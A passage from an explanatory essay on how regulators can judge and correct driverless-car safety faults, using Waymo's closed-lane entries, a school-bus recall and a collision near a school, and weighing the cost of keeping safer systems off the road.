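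Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, so these events don't appear in its crash statistics. But the filing and the DMV together describe only 16 entries into closed lanes. Even 16 independent entries without a collision would be compatible with a 17% chance of a collision each time, and these entries came in clusters, which makes the evidence weaker. NASA had similar evidence when shuttles with eroded O-rings returned safely.

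The people at risk are also different from those who benefit. A construction crew working at night gains nothing from the injuries that Waymo prevents on city streets. Like the asthma patients, the crew could face a much higher risk even as average safety improves.

The regulator's condition concerns the correction, so Waymo could in principle meet it without finding the cause, for example by loading every planned closure into the cars' maps and keeping the cars away. The July filing describes measures of this kind, but they can't cover a lane that police closed five minutes ago. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules for some of these emergencies. Driverless cars must stay out of an area that emergency responders have closed to them, and any already inside must leave. This limits the harm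 no matter what the cars fail to recognise, as long as the warning reaches them in time.

For the remaining closures, Waymo needs to know what confuses the cars so that it can test a fix in the right situations. If the trigger is a certain spacing of cones next to heavy traffic, Waymo can build hundreds of different examples on a test track or in simulation. If the cars entered none of 300 different closures of this kind, the rule of three would put their entry rate below 1%.

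A separate problem with school buses suggests that these corrections are hard to verify. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, so an update may have introduced the fault. Waymo reported that it had fully deployed a correction by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began to examine a year later whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after its deployment.

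A regulator can also look for a cause without stopping the service. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened its *Investigation* after that single collision. A careful human might have hit the child too, and one collision hardly changes the average. But thousands of cars pass schools, and if the software drives too fast past double-parked vehicles at drop-off time, investigators can find the problem before it causes another collision.

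### The cost of withholding a safer system

If a safer car is kept off the road, a more dangerous driver may make its trips instead. On Waymo's figures, average human drivers have 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles on city streets than its cars do. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on such streets. If an average ride covers five miles, and passengers would otherwise travel the same distance with an average driver, banning the whole service would cause about eight extra injury crashes a week, or 400 a year.

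Waiting until driverless cars are nearly perfect could lead to far more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves, also of RAND, modelled the effects of allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early use saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, partly because the cars improve with experience on the road. In some scenarios, it saved hundreds of thousands more lives over several decades.

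The model supports deploying safer cars early, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular car is safer on a particular kind of road. The case for early deployment also depends on people continuing to accept the cars. If a robotaxi killed three road workers in a closed lane that the company had known about for months, the public might turn against the whole technology, including the cars that prevent injuries in cities. Reimer thinks companies will need cars that are far safer than human drivers if they want to expand.

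Nobody can yet calculate how much harm California's freeway ban does. Human drivers crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, so driverless cars have fewer crashes to prevent there, but some passengers will now take longer routes through the city. The harm is probably much less than a complete ban would do, and Waymo can reduce it by correcting the fault quickly.

A hospital can restrict a model in the same way. In the invented pneumonia trial, following the model for everyone reduced deaths from 96 to 90. If the hospital used it only for patients without asthma and kept sending those with asthma to intensive care, 78 would die.
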